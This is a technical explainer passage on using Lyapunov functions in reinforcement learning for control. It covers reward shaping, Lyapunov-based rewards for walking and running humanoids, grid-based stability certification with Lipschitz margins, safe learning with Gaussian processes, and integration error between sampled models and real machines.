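| γ | Cost alone | Adding W(x_{t+1}) − W(x_t) | Adding γW(x_{t+1}) − W(x_t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2x | 0.6x | 1.2x |
| 0.5 | 1.056x | 0.635x | 1.056x |
| 0.9 | 0.774x | 0.689x | 0.774x |
| 1 | 0.712x | 0.712x | 0.712x |

With the plain increment, the state converges at every discount factor, even at γ = 0, where only the next reward counts. The discounted variant makes no difference at any of them.

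### Shaping that leaves the optimal policy alone

The variant doesn't change which policy is best, because its terms cancel between consecutive steps. For example, W(x_1) enters with weight γ at the end of the first step and −γ at the start of the second. After N steps only −W(x_0) + γ^N W(x_N) is left, and the second term tends to zero as N grows if W is bounded. Every policy's total then shifts by the same amount, −W(x_0). In the running example W is unbounded, but γ^N x_N² still tends to zero under any policy whose discounted cost is finite.

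Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that a term of this discounted form preserves the optimal policy for any function of the state, which they call a potential. They also proved a converse: any other term that depends on the transition may lead to a suboptimal policy, unless the designer knows more about the problem. The plain increment is such a term whenever γ is below 1, and in the running example the designer wants to change the optimal policy.

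Potential-based shaping can lower the cost even when the loop diverges. On the diverging loop 1.056x, W = 10x² rises by 1.15x² at each step, but at γ = 0.5 the shaping term γW(x_{t+1}) − W(x_t) is −4.42x². The term is negative as long as W grows by a factor of less than 1/γ per step, so at γ = 0.5 W can almost double without a penalty. At γ = 0.99 W can grow by only about 1%, but a negative shaping term still does not establish that W fell.

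Potential-based shaping can change the speed of learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner given the shaping term makes the same updates as one given the original reward but with its initial value estimates set from the potential. The critic therefore learns faster with a good potential and slower with a bad one, which introduces errors it must correct.

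Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that are not potential-based. Suppose a designer rewards every fall in W = x² but does not penalize a rise. Moving from x = 1 to x = 2 then brings no penalty, moving back brings a reward of 3, and the policy can repeat this forever. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with the discounted difference, single steps around a loop may still be rewarded, but no policy can raise its total by looping. The plain increment does not reward loops either because, by the identity above, it amounts to a penalty on every state away from the target.

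The invariance result assumes an endless run, but training episodes stop. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the last term, γ^N W(x_N), then remains and depends on where the policy ends up. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 100 steps, it amounts to a final penalty of 0.37W(x_100). In a stabilization task, this bias at least favors the desired behavior, because it penalizes ending far from the target.

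### Replacing a long horizon with a good W

Westenbroek and colleagues use the plain increment because it changes the optimal policy. With ordinary cost functions, stability requires discount factors near 1, which in turn require a lot of training data. That much data is tolerable in simulation but hard to collect on a real robot. They therefore put the long-run information into W so that the algorithm can solve a problem with a smaller discount factor.

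At γ = 0, the policy minimizes W(x_{t+1}) − W(x_t) + c(x_t, u_t), which doesn't depend on anything after the next state. Suppose that at every state some action lowers W by at least the cost of the step. Then the minimizing action also lowers W by at least its own cost, so W falls at every state where the cost is positive. If the cost is positive everywhere except the target, W is a Lyapunov function for the resulting closed loop. In the running example, W = 10x² meets the condition. The minimizing action is u = −0.6x, which lowers W by 6.4x² at a cost of 4.6x².

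The scale of W matters here, even though multiplying a Lyapunov function by a positive constant gives another Lyapunov function. W = x² is also a control Lyapunov function for the example, but at γ = 0 it leads to the closed loop 1.09x, which diverges because the penalty on control effort outweighs the reward for reducing W. For W = wx², the condition holds once w reaches 6.86, the coefficient of the optimal undiscounted cost, though convergence only requires w above 2.

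If W is only a rough guess, lowering it at every step may be impossible. A larger γ then helps, because the policy can let W rise now so that it falls further later. Westenbroek and colleagues describe the result as a learned correction to W. Let J̃ be the discounted total of the new cost. Under conditions on γ and the quality of the policy, W + γJ̃ falls along the closed loop. At γ = 0 there is no correction, and at γ = 1, with an optimal policy, the correction replaces W entirely with the optimal undiscounted cost. The designer can thus choose γ according to how much they trust W, though a larger correction requires more data.

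### Trials on a quadruped, a cart-pole and a biped

Westenbroek and colleagues tested this on two real machines, both times improving an existing controller instead of learning one from scratch. The first was the four-legged robot mentioned earlier, a Unitree A1, whose model-based controller tracked the commanded speed poorly. A small network learned to adjust the accelerations this controller commanded. W came from the simplified linear model, and γ was 0. After five minutes of data (30 runs of 10 seconds), the robot followed the commanded speed much more closely. In another trial, the robot carried a load of about a third of its mass, and one minute of data cut the gait-tracking error to about a third of its earlier value.

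The second machine was a cart with a pendulum that has to swing up from hanging and then balance. A policy trained in simulation failed on the hardware. Designing W by hand is hard for this system, so the critic from the simulated training served as W. That training had used γ = 0.999 and about 18,600 seconds of simulated data. A second, smaller network then learned on the real cart, with γ = 0, to add a correction to the original policy's voltage. After one 10-second run (5,000 data points), the controller swung the pendulum up and balanced it, but it was jerky near the top and failed from some starting positions. After a second run, it was reliable and recovered from pushes.

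They measured in simulation how much less experience their method needed than training with standard cost functions. For each row of the table, they searched over discount factors and other settings for both methods and kept the best result. The A1 and biped rows show how much experience each method needed to reach a comparable tracking error. The pendulum rows show how much each needed to produce its first stabilizing policy.

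| Simulated task | Steps with the increment | Steps with the standard cost |
|---|---|---|
| A1 tracking a speed | 2,000 | 24,000 |
| A1 carrying a load | 22,000 | 48,000 |
| Biped with doubled link masses | 40,000 | not reached after 1.2 million |
| Pendulum, torque limit 20 | 2,500 | 46,000 |
| Pendulum, torque limit 4 | 99,000 | 194,500 |

The difference was most striking for the biped. Under its model-based controller, it fell within a few steps once its masses had doubled. Training with the increment produced a stable gait after 40,000 time steps, or 40 seconds of walking. The standard cost, which penalized distance from the target motion, produced its best policy after 620,000 time steps, and that policy kept the biped upright but tracked the gait less well.

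Not all of this is evidence for the increment itself. The reward on the A1 combined the change in W with a penalty on the size of the action and had no separate tracking-error term. At γ = 0, using the change in W is equivalent to penalizing W at the next state, so the A1 comparison is partly between two ways of measuring tracking error, one of which uses a model of the robot. For the loaded A1, γ = 0.99 was best for both cost functions, so a shorter horizon cannot explain the saving there.

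The pendulum comparison is cleaner. Both methods used the same cost on state and action, one added only the increment of W, and each used its best discount factor. The comparison also shows what happens as W gets worse. W was based on the assumption of unlimited torque, so it favoured swinging the pendulum straight up. With a torque limit of 20 this was nearly right, and adding the increment reduced the data needed by about 95%. With a limit of 4 the motor was often too weak to lower W at all. Learning then required a larger discount factor, and the increment reduced the data needed by only about half.

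A candidate taken from simulation can also stop being useful when the machine differs too much from the simulated one. In simulated cart-pole tests, Westenbroek and colleagues tripled the cart's weight and friction and made the pendulum 25% longer and heavier. The original policy then failed from all ten test positions. Over ten random seeds, adding the increment and learning a correction at γ = 0 restored the swing-up faster than continuing the original training, and scored better even on the original reward. But when they halved the pendulum's length and mass, the method failed. They suggest that the old critic may no longer have been a usable candidate, and leave open how to tell in advance.

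### Two reward terms for a walking robot

Most humanoid robots that learn to walk do so in simulation, with data in abundance, so the short horizon matters less. The attraction there is a simpler reward. Li, Olkin and colleagues (2025), in *CLF-RL*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to follow a reference gait that a planner had computed from a model. The reference specifies 21 quantities over time, including the positions of the centre of mass and the swinging foot, the orientation of the pelvis and the angles of the arms. Let η collect the errors in these quantities and in their rates of change. The candidate is

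V = ηᵀPη,

where P comes from a Riccati equation. The equation assumes that the controller can set the acceleration of each quantity directly, as with the cart on a frictionless track. V is zero when the robot is exactly on the reference, so the target is now a moving one.

The reward has two terms built from V:

w_v exp(−V_t/σ) − w_d clip((ΔV_t + κV_t)/s, 0, 1).

The first, the tracking term, is largest on the reference and shrinks as V grows, at a rate set by σ. The second, the decay term, compares the increment with the required decrease. If V falls by at least the fraction κ, the penalty is zero. If V falls more slowly or rises, the penalty grows in proportion to the shortfall, with the constant s setting the scale, until it reaches its cap. Li and colleagues gave the tracking term a weight of 10 and the decay term a weight of 2. They also divided the increment by the time step, which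 only rescales κ and s. The rest of the reward encourages the controller to keep the standing foot in place and discourages large torques, jerky actions and joint angles near their limits.

The clip at zero does more than tidy up the numbers. Without the clip, the telescoping identity would apply, and the decay term would add up to

−V_0 + (1 − γ) Σ γ^t V_{t+1} + κ Σ γ^t V_t,

divided by s. Apart from the constant, this is just a further charge on V, of much the same kind as the tracking term. With the clip, an especially fast fall earns nothing and cannot pay for a later rise, so a robot that keeps swinging towards the reference and away again pays for every outward swing. Li and colleagues liken the decay term to potential-based shaping, but the clip takes it out of that class, and it can therefore change which policy is best.

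Li and colleagues also tried a smooth version that replaces the clip with tanh. It gives a bonus when V falls faster than required, and the bonus and penalty level off at the same maximum. In principle, this brings back the loophole of the one-sided reward. A policy could raise V sharply in one step, take a single maximum penalty, and then collect a bonus on each of many steps back down. The tracking term discourages this. They mention a different drawback, which is that the smooth term can dominate the total reward if its weight is too high.

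### What the decay term contributed

In simulation, Li and colleagues compared a policy trained with both the tracking and decay terms to one trained with the tracking term alone. This is the most direct test of the increment on a humanoid, since nothing else in the reward changed. Both policies followed the commanded speed reasonably well, but the one trained with the decay term stayed closer to it during steady walking, forwards and backwards. The two policies responded similarly to changes in speed.

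That gain is modest, and it appears in steady walking, which is unexpected because a term meant to enforce convergence should have its effect while the robot is converging. But when the error has settled at a constant value, ΔV is zero and the decay term still imposes a penalty of κV/s, so it acts as extra weight on tracking. The result is therefore equally consistent with a larger penalty on error. A third policy, trained with a larger tracking weight and no decay term, would show whether the increment contributed anything more.

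The robustness tests made a broader comparison, between policies trained with V and a baseline policy trained on a hand-tuned reward with more than a dozen terms and no reference gait. In simulation, Li and colleagues shifted the torso's centre of mass at random by up to 5 centimetres horizontally. Across 50 such shifts, the speed of the policies trained with V varied much less than the baseline's. These policies also kept closer to the commanded speed when 8 kilograms were added to the torso. On the real robot, Li and colleagues loaded a backpack with 1.765 or 3.55 kilograms. The policy trained with V walked as before, but the baseline got noticeably worse, and with the heavier load it drifted off the course and into a table.

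Outdoors, the policy trained with V walked about 400 metres over concrete, tiles and gentle ramps without a failure. The baseline lacked the reference gait, V and the decay term, so these results support the combination of all three but cannot show how much the increment contributed.

Neither V nor the reference is part of the finished controller. The policy receives joint angles, joint velocities, the direction of gravity, the commanded speed and a clock signal for the gait. Only the critic receives the reference, and only during training. This keeps the controller light, but it also means that the robot does not monitor whether V is decreasing while it walks.

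### Where V is not a control Lyapunov function

The assumption behind P, that the controller can set every acceleration directly, holds for a walking robot only under special conditions. Crismariu and Cosner (2026), who use the same type of reward in *MARCH*, state that V is a control Lyapunov function while the robot stands on one flat foot, provided that the robot has full control of its motion in that phase and that the tracked quantities determine its configuration locally. The result does not extend to foot strikes, other changes of contact, or the complete walking cycle. They also state that V is unlikely to be a true control Lyapunov function for their task and that the reward does not guarantee stability or safety.

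When a running robot has both feet off the ground, its centre of mass follows a ballistic path that the motors cannot alter. If the position of the centre of mass is the only error and it is drifting away from the reference, V rises until the robot lands, and the decay term penalizes the policy for something outside its control. When a foot strikes the ground, velocities jump, and V can jump with them. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that fast enough convergence between impacts can outweigh these jumps, but a reward encourages such convergence without enforcing it.

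Olkin and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for rewards of this form is exponentially stable near the target if V is a true control Lyapunov function and certain other conditions hold, but their proof does not cover the impacts that occur in walking. For humanoids, V is therefore best regarded as a well-chosen measure of error, and its usefulness has to be established by experiment.

### Running

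Olkin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Stability*, applied the two terms to running on the same model of robot. They lowered the weight of the decay term to 1 and added a reward for the right sequence of contacts. This reward encourages the robot to keep its standing foot still and penalizes ground forces during flight. The robot ran on a treadmill at about 2.2 metres per second while the researchers threw dodgeballs at it and sent wooden planks down the belt towards its feet. It recovered in all six tests they show. Outdoors, it stayed within 25 centimetres of a straight line once it settled.

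The main improvement reported in that work, a tracking error about 1.7 times smaller, came from changing the reference motion. One set of policies tracked references computed with the robot's full dynamics, and the other tracked references that ignored forces. Both sets used the decay term, so the comparison does not measure the increment's effect.

A later study, *Chasing Autonomy* (Olkin, Compton and colleagues, 2026), did vary the reward. It compared the two-term reward with a "mimic" reward, a kind researchers commonly use to copy human movement. The mimic reward has ten terms, which score joints, body positions, orientations and velocities. Its total weight was 15, equal to the combined weight of the tracking and decay terms, and each pair of policies tracked the same reference. Across 200 simulated robots per policy, the two-term reward gave a lower tracking error on all four kinds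 of reference.

The results for commanded speed were more mixed. At 1.4 metres per second, with the same optimized references and the same additional terms for speed, the average forward error was 0.16 metres per second with the two-term reward and 0.29 with the mimic reward. At 3.2 metres per second, the error was 0.08 with the two-term reward and 0.07 with the mimic reward, a difference well within the variation between trials.

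This is a fairer comparison than the one with the hand-tuned baseline, but the mimic reward lacks both the decay term and the matrix P, which weighs the errors against one another and links each position error to its velocity. Either omission could explain the lower error. On the real robot, the policy trained with V and optimized human motion reached 3.3 metres per second on a treadmill and ran more than 250 metres outdoors without a break.

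### Walking on sparse footholds

A badly placed foot is more likely to end a run on stepping stones than on open ground. In *Walk the PLANC*, Dai, Compton and colleagues (2026) combined the two-term reward with a planner that works out where and when each foot should land. In 4,096 simulated trials per terrain, the resulting policy crossed the hardest flat stones every time and the hardest stones of varying height in 97% of trials. A baseline trained without the planner or V crossed the same flat stones in 56% of trials and the stones of varying height in none.

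The baseline's zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the baseline had never practised on stones of varying height. When Dai and colleagues trained it on the full set of terrains, it learned to stand still, so they taught it to walk on level ground first and then trained it only on flat stones. Their other comparisons removed parts of the planner. Success on the hardest terrain fell to 88% with fixed step timing and to 94% when the planner no longer regulated the body's vertical motion. All of these policies kept the decay term, so the experiments show that a good reference matters a great deal on this terrain but don't isolate the effect of the decay term.

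Crismariu and Cosner studied a harder version in which the stones also alternate from side to side. They compared three rewards over 1,024 simulated episodes each. With the terms based on V, the robot covered 3.43 metres on average before the episode ended. It covered 1.02 metres with a quadratic penalty on the tracking error and 0.75 metres with no reference. The gap between the first two suggests that the form of the reward can matter even when the reference is the same. However, the quadratic penalty replaced the whole V-based reward, including its tracking term, so here too the decay term is only one possible cause.

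After training, the V-based method and a baseline trained without a model covered similar distances. The V-based teacher policy, which has access to the true positions of the stones, needed 10,000 training episodes, compared with 20,000 for the baseline. Training took about the same time, though, because computing the references made each episode slower. Of the camera-based policies that then learned from these teachers, those from the V-based method walked more smoothly, with at least 12% less joint torque and 39% less angular jerk.

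The final camera-based policy crossed a random course of four stones in 66.7% of 1,024 simulated trials. In the hardware tests, Crismariu and Cosner kept adjusting the set-up until the robot made one successful crossing, and they claim no success rate for those tests.

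## Allowing for sampling, untested states and model error

Lyapunov's theorem requires V to fall at every state of a level set except the target. A computer can test only finitely many states, and it usually predicts the next state with a model instead of observing the machine. Requiring V to fall by an extra amount, called the margin, can compensate for both limitations. If V falls by enough at each tested state, it also falls at nearby untested states, even when the prediction is slightly wrong. Near the target, V is too small to fall by any fixed amount, so that region needs a separate argument.

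### Discrete time and discrete states

A digital controller acts at discrete times, but the machine's position and speed can still take any value in their range. A grid makes the states discrete by picking out a finite number of them. Lyapunov's theorem in its discrete-time form already applies to a continuum of states, so a controller that acts at intervals needs no new condition. Li and van Kampen (2025) conflate discrete time with discrete states in *Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*. They derive a discrete-time measure because, they write, the condition for asymptotic stability rests on a continuous state-action space and does not carry over directly to a discrete one.

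The definition of stability depends on that continuum. Pellegrino (2023) gives the example of a loop that doubles x while |x| < 1 and otherwise sends it to 0. Every trajectory ends at 0, yet 0 is unstable, because even a trajectory that starts at 0.001 grows past 1 before it returns. If the only states are the multiples of 0.1 between −2 and 2, however, the only state within 0.05 of 0 is 0 itself, which the loop leaves unchanged. Choosing δ = 0.05 then satisfies both parts of the definition, and 0 counts as asymptotically stable. The same argument works for every fixed point on every finite grid, so satisfying the definition on a grid is no evidence about the machine.

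On a finite grid, every trajectory must reach the target if each transition leads from one grid point to another and V falls at every point except the target, because no trajectory can then revisit a state before reaching the target. But a real machine's next state usually lands between grid points, and rounding it to the nearest one changes the behaviour. With a spacing of 0.1, for example, the converging loop 0.9x and the diverging loop 1.1x both send 0.4 back to 0.4 after rounding. It is safer to use the grid only as a list of states to test, and to compute V at the next state without rounding.

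### From the tested states to the states between them

Testing only at grid points can miss states where V increases. In the running example, x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t with V = x², the policy u = −0.7x + 0.2 sin²(10πx) equals −0.7x at every multiple of 0.1, so V falls by 75% at each of these states except the target. But at x = 0.15, the next state is 0.275, and V more than triples.

To exclude such cases, one has to limit how fast the functions can change. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a Lipschitz constant for each of them: L_π for the policy, L_f for the dynamics and L_v for V. They measure distance by adding up the absolute differences in all coordinates. Let τ be the grid radius, the largest distance from any state to the nearest tested one. Take an untested state x and a tested state y within τ of it, and write F for the closed loop. Then

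ΔV(x) = ΔV(y) + [V(F(x)) − V(F(y))] + [V(y) − V(x)].

The margin comes from bounding the two brackets:

- V changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, so V(y) − V(x) is at most L_v·τ.
- The actions at x and y differ by at most L_π·τ, so state and action together differ by at most (L_π + 1)τ.
- The next states then differ by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, so V(F(x)) − V(F(y)) is at most L_v L_f(L_π + 1)τ.

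Adding these bounds gives ΔV(x) ≤ ΔV(y) + L_Δv·τ, where

L_Δv = L_v L_f(L_π + 1) + L_v.

If V falls by more than L_Δv·τ at every tested state, it therefore falls at all the states in between.

This assumes that the next state F(y) is known. Berkenkamp and colleagues estimate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. After n measurements, the model predicts the next state μ_n with uncertainty σ_n. They assume that the true next state lies within β_n σ_n of the prediction, with a chosen probability and for all states and actions at once. Since an error of that size changes V by at most L_v β_n σ_n, the upper confidence bound on V at the next state is

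u_n(y) = V(μ_n) + L_v β_n σ_n.

(With its subscript, u_n is a bound on V and not an action.) The full test is

u_n(y) < V(y) − L_Δv·τ.

If the check passes at every tested state in a level set, then, with the chosen probability, V decreases throughout the set, and the set is therefore part of the region of attraction. A careful check also includes tested states just outside the boundary, because one of them may be the nearest tested state to a state just inside.

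With the margin included, the wavy policy fails the test at every point. The policy's slope reaches about 7, which makes L_Δv about 21. With test points 0.1 apart, τ is 0.05, and V must decrease by 1.06 at each point. V never exceeds 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, so it cannot decrease by that much.

### The margin in the running example

With the plain policy u = −0.7x on the same interval, the slope of V = x² is at most 2, so L_v = 2. The dynamics have L_f = 1.2 and the policy has L_π = 0.7. Hence

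L_Δv = 2 × 1.2 × 1.7 + 2 = 6.08.

The closed loop halves x, so V falls by 0.75x². With a perfect model, the test passes where 0.75x² > 6.08τ. A prediction error of up to 0.01 adds 0.02 to the right-hand side.

| Grid radius τ | Points on [−1, 1] | Largest prediction error | Test passes beyond a distance of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 0.285 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.186 |

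The controller brings x to 0 from all of these states, so the failures at short distances in the first two rows come from the test, not the controller. With a finer grid, the untested gap shrinks only with the square root of τ, so a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many points. Reducing the gap to a distance of 0.01 would take about 81,000 points for a system with a single state variable.

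No uniform grid closes the gap completely. Because V cannot fall below zero, no controller can pass the test at points y where V(y) is at most L_Δv·τ. The fixed margins used in training have the same limitation.

Prediction error makes part of the gap unavoidable. Suppose the model predicts 0.5x but the machine moves to 0.5x + 0.01. The state then settles at 0.02 instead of 0, so no sound test could certify convergence to the target given only that the error is at most 0.01 everywhere. The gap of 0.186 is much larger than 0.02 because the constants are based on the steepest slope of V, while V is almost flat near the target.

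### Closing the gap around the target

Bobiti and Lazar (2016), in *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems*, replace the single constant with local ones. For each tested state, they compute the slope of the increment at that point and a bound on how much its curvature can add within the surrounding cell. In the running example, the increment is −0.75x², so the slope has size 1.5|x| and the curvature adds at most 0.75τ². The test then requires

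0.75x² > 1.5|x|τ + 0.75τ²,

which holds for |x| above 2.41τ. At τ = 0.01 the gap is 0.024 instead of 0.285, and it now shrinks in proportion to τ.

Local constants also allow cells of different sizes. Bobiti and Lazar start with a coarse grid and split only the cells that fail. In the running example, one cell can cover 0.5 to 1, the next 0.25 to 0.5, and so on. Seven cells on each side are enough to reach below 0.01, whereas the uniform grid needed about 81,000 points.

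Even so, a finite grid cannot verify strict decrease all the way to the target at 0, because ΔV = 0 there and the cell containing it fails the test. Bobiti and Lazar use the linear approximation of the closed loop to cover the region around the target. If the approximation is stable, the Lyapunov equation yields a quadratic function that also falls for the nonlinear loop in some neighbourhood of the target, because the nonlinear terms vanish faster than the linear ones. For the loop x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + x_t², for example, x² changes by the factor (0.5 + x)² at each step and therefore falls whenever 0 < |x| < 0.5. A grid is needed only for states outside such a neighbourhood.

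The grid and the linear analysis may use different Lyapunov functions. Bobiti and Lazar prove that the two results combine if the gap in the grid lies inside a set that trajectories never leave and in which the local function shows convergence. Along a trajectory that starts further out, the first function keeps decreasing until the trajectory enters this inner set, where the local function shows that it converges. Without a local function, one can still check that every step from the gap lands inside the outer level set. This shows that the trajectory stays in the level set, but not that it converges.

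The linear analysis applies to a neural policy only if the network holds the system exactly at rest at the target and is smooth there. ReLU networks are piecewise linear and can have a kink at the target, so a single linear approximation may not describe the closed loop on all sides. The model's error must also shrink to zero as the state approaches the target, fast enough not to cancel the decrease in the Lyapunov function.

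Berkenkamp and colleagues instead assume an initial policy that already stabilizes a small set of states around the target, and define the starting confidence bounds so that this policy's actions in that set pass automatically. Convergence near the target then depends on this assumption rather than on the grid. The assumption covers only the initial policy, so a retrained network that acts differently near the target needs its own argument for convergence there.

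### The number of states to test

The test requires much more computation as state variables are added. With q state variables, each ranging from −1 to 1, a uniform grid of cubic cells needs (q/τ)^q points to keep every state within τ of a tested one.

| State variables | Points at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 27 million |
| 4 | 25.6 billion |

A quadrotor model with 12 state variables would need about 10³⁷ points. Local constants and cells of unequal size reduce this count, but Bobiti and Lazar note that it still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Their test handles each cell independently, so many processors can share the work.

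The number of samples saved by uneven sampling depends on the system. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) uses the continuous-time version of the test and adds samples only where the test fails. For an oscillator with two state variables, this took fewer than 500 samples, whereas an earlier method had used 9 million evenly spaced ones. For another system with two variables, 96 samples were enough to cover a distance of 1 from the target, but a distance of 5 took 116,843, and 500,000 were not enough for a distance of 10.

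The test can fail on a steep policy even when the policy works well. Hsieh and colleagues examined a pendulum under a neural controller that reacted very abruptly. The system's Lipschitz bounds were around 10,000, compared with 10 to 100 for the others in that group. The proof would have required cells less than 0.0001 across, so the method stopped without a proof after 78,182 samples. A separate verifier with access to the equations then confirmed that V was a valid Lyapunov function. A designer who plans to certify a network this way therefore has good reason to keep it from becoming steep during training.

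The constants must also be true upper bounds. Hsieh and colleagues assume they are given, but engineers often estimate them. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026), for instance, applies a margin based on an estimated constant to power supplies for electric railways. If the estimate is too low, the margin is too small and the certificate may be wrong. Some verifiers avoid uniform grids, including *Hyperlyve* (2026), which certifies stability exactly for deep ReLU networks.

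### Learning with the margin

Berkenkamp and colleagues use their test during learning as well as after it. Their algorithm collects data only where it can show that the system will recover. It repeats these steps:

1. Adjust the policy to lower its predicted cost and the margin violation.
2. Find the largest level set V ≤ c in which every tested state passes the test.
3. List the state-action pairs in this set whose upper bound on V at the next state is at most c. These actions keep the state inside the level set.
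4. Drive the system to the listed pair whose outcome is most uncertain, using the current policy as a backup.
5. Measure the next state and update the Gaussian process.

If a policy update shrinks the level set, the algorithm can go back to the previous policy, which has already passed the check. For an idealized version of the algorithm, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the system stays in the region of attraction with the chosen probability. They also prove that, after finitely many measurements, this version explores at least as much as a hypothetical learner given the next value of V to a fixed accuracy throughout the safe set. The idealized version is intractable because it has to find the best policy and level set jointly, and the exploration proof does not cover the practical algorithm.

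The policy update minimizes the following sum over the grid:

Σ [c(x, π(x)) + γJ(μ_n(x, π(x))) + λ(u_n(x) − V(x) + L_Δv·τ)].

The first two terms are the usual actor objective. The last term is the amount by which the test fails, multiplied by the penalty weight λ. It discourages actions with uncertain outcomes, which raise u_n, and steep policies, which raise L_Δv. Li and van Kampen's flight-control method builds on the same margin and objective.

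Berkenkamp and colleagues' experiment set λ = 1 and used the critic J as the Lyapunov candidate V. With an exact model and no grid margin, the penalty then raises the weight on J at the next state from γ to γ + 1. In the running example with cost x² + 10u² and γ = 0.5, J = 2.73x² and the optimal policy takes x to 1.056x, so the state diverges. With the penalty, one policy update with J held fixed gives a policy that takes x to 0.85x, so the state converges.

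However, the objective does not enforce the test, because a large decrease at one state can offset a rise at another, as with the average increment in LAC. The guarantee comes from step 2, which checks each state separately and shrinks the level set if any fails.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright, with a motor too weak to recover once the pendulum leaned beyond a certain angle. The initial model was linear, assumed too small a mass and ignored friction, so the policy derived from it pushed too weakly and worked only near upright. The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The new policy performed much better than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

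The experiment departed from the theorem in several ways, including its choice of β_n. The theorem requires a β_n that depends on the noise, the assumed size of the model error and how informative the data can be. Berkenkamp and colleagues found the resulting bounds too conservative for efficient learning and fixed β_n at 2. They acknowledge that the decrease then holds with high probability at each state separately, but not at all states together. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of outcomes for a single normally distributed prediction, but the chance of at least one miss over a whole grid can be much higher. A miss does harm only where the decrease has a small margin, which may be why the experiment showed no harm.

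Their other changes matter less. They used local Lipschitz constants for V, which preserves the guarantee if each constant is valid where it is applied. Their J was piecewise linear, although the theory assumes a smooth V. J was also a discounted cost, which need not decrease even when the closed loop is stable, but the test in step 2 would detect a candidate that increases. The result is good evidence that the method works on a system with two state variables. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that larger systems would need an adaptive grid.

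### Holding an action between samples

The Gaussian process in that experiment also had to correct integration errors, which arise because a machine moves continuously while a simulation advances it in steps. They can reverse the sign of the increment, as with the simulated spring.

Consider the system ẋ = x + u with the policy u = −2.5x. The controller measures x, computes the action and holds it for one second. A single Euler step gives

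x_{t+1} = x_t + (x_t − 2.5x_t) = −0.5x_t.

In reality x keeps changing while the action stays fixed. Solving the differential equation with constant u gives the true next state,

x_{t+1} = e·x_t + (e − 1)u_t = −1.58x_t.

With V = x², the Euler model predicts an increment of −0.75x², but the true increment is +1.49x². The derivative V̇ = −3x² is negative too, so a designer who checked both it and the simulated increment would approve a controller that diverges. Shorter holding times bring the model and the machine together:

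| Holding time (seconds) | Euler model | True system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85x | 0.84x |
| 0.5 | 0.25x | 0.03x |
| 0.8 | −0.2x | −0.84x |
| 1 | −0.5x | −1.58x |

The true loop becomes unstable at a holding time of about 0.85 seconds, but the Euler model stays stable up to 1.33 seconds. The error is this large because the uncontrolled state grows by a factor of 2.7 in one second. It is smaller for ẋ = 0.2x + u, the slower system behind the running example. There, the policy u = −0.7x takes the state from x to 0.45x in one second, compared with 0.5x in the Euler model.

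In *Sufficient conditions for stabilization of sampled-data nonlinear systems via discrete-time approximations*, Nešić, Teel and Kokotović give two conditions that are together sufficient for the stability of an approximate model to carry over to the machine. The first is that the model's error over one step shrinks faster than the sampling period T (the time between measurements), so that halving T more than halves the error. The second is that the model has a Lyapunov function for every small T, that these functions fall at each step by an amount proportional to T, and that their bounds and Lipschitz constants do not depend on T.

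The proof uses the same idea as the grid margin. Away from the target, V falls by at least some multiple of T on the model. The model's error changes V by at most V's Lipschitz constant times an amount that shrinks faster than T, so for small enough T, at least half the decrease remains on the machine. Close to the target, the decrease tends to zero and the argument fails. The proof therefore establishes practical stability, which means that trajectories approach a ball around the target but need not converge to the target itself. The designer can make the ball as small as desired by sampling faster.

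Stability of the model for every small T does not guarantee stability of the real system. Nešić and colleagues show this with the cart on a frictionless track, whose acceleration is the action, under the policy u = −p/T − 2v/T, where p is position and v is velocity. On the Euler model, the cart converges to rest for every small T. If the real cart starts at p = 0 with v = 1, it is back at p = 0 at the end of every period, and its velocity there alternates between −1 and 1 forever. Faster sampling does not help because the policy grows steeper as T shrinks. Euler's method omits the term T²u/2 from the position, and with u proportional to 1/T this term shrinks only as fast as T, which violates the first condition. A learned policy could do the same if the designer shortened the time step and retrained without limiting the policy's steepness.

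Integration error can also make the region of attraction look larger than it is. For the system ẋ = x³ + u, Nešić and colleagues chose u = −x − x³, which makes the Euler model converge from every initial state. In simulations, the true system converged only from initial states between −5.1 and 5.1 at T = 0.1, and between −1 and 1 at T = 1. A policy designed on a more accurate, second-order model widened these ranges to ±5.8 and ±1.5.

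The hardware often fixes the sampling period. *A framework for stabilization of nonlinear sampled-data systems* (Nešić and Teel, 2004) extends the theory to this case, where smaller integration steps within each period make the model more accurate. For ẋ = x + u with u = −2.5x held for one second, ten Euler steps of 0.1 seconds give −1.39x, which is larger in magnitude than x and so shows the instability. A simulator used for training should therefore take several integration steps for each action.

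Reinforcement-learning methods can also account for integration error in their constraints. Osinenko, Beckenbach and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement learning method with closed-loop stability guarantee*, start from a known control Lyapunov function and choose the action and the critic's weights together at each sample, requiring the critic's value to decrease. They predict the next state with one Euler step of length h and bound its error by the product of the state's maximum speed, the Lipschitz constant of that speed and h². The decrease they require is proportional to h, so it outweighs the error when h is small. Their guarantee is also limited to practical stability, and they impose no constraint inside a small ball around the target.

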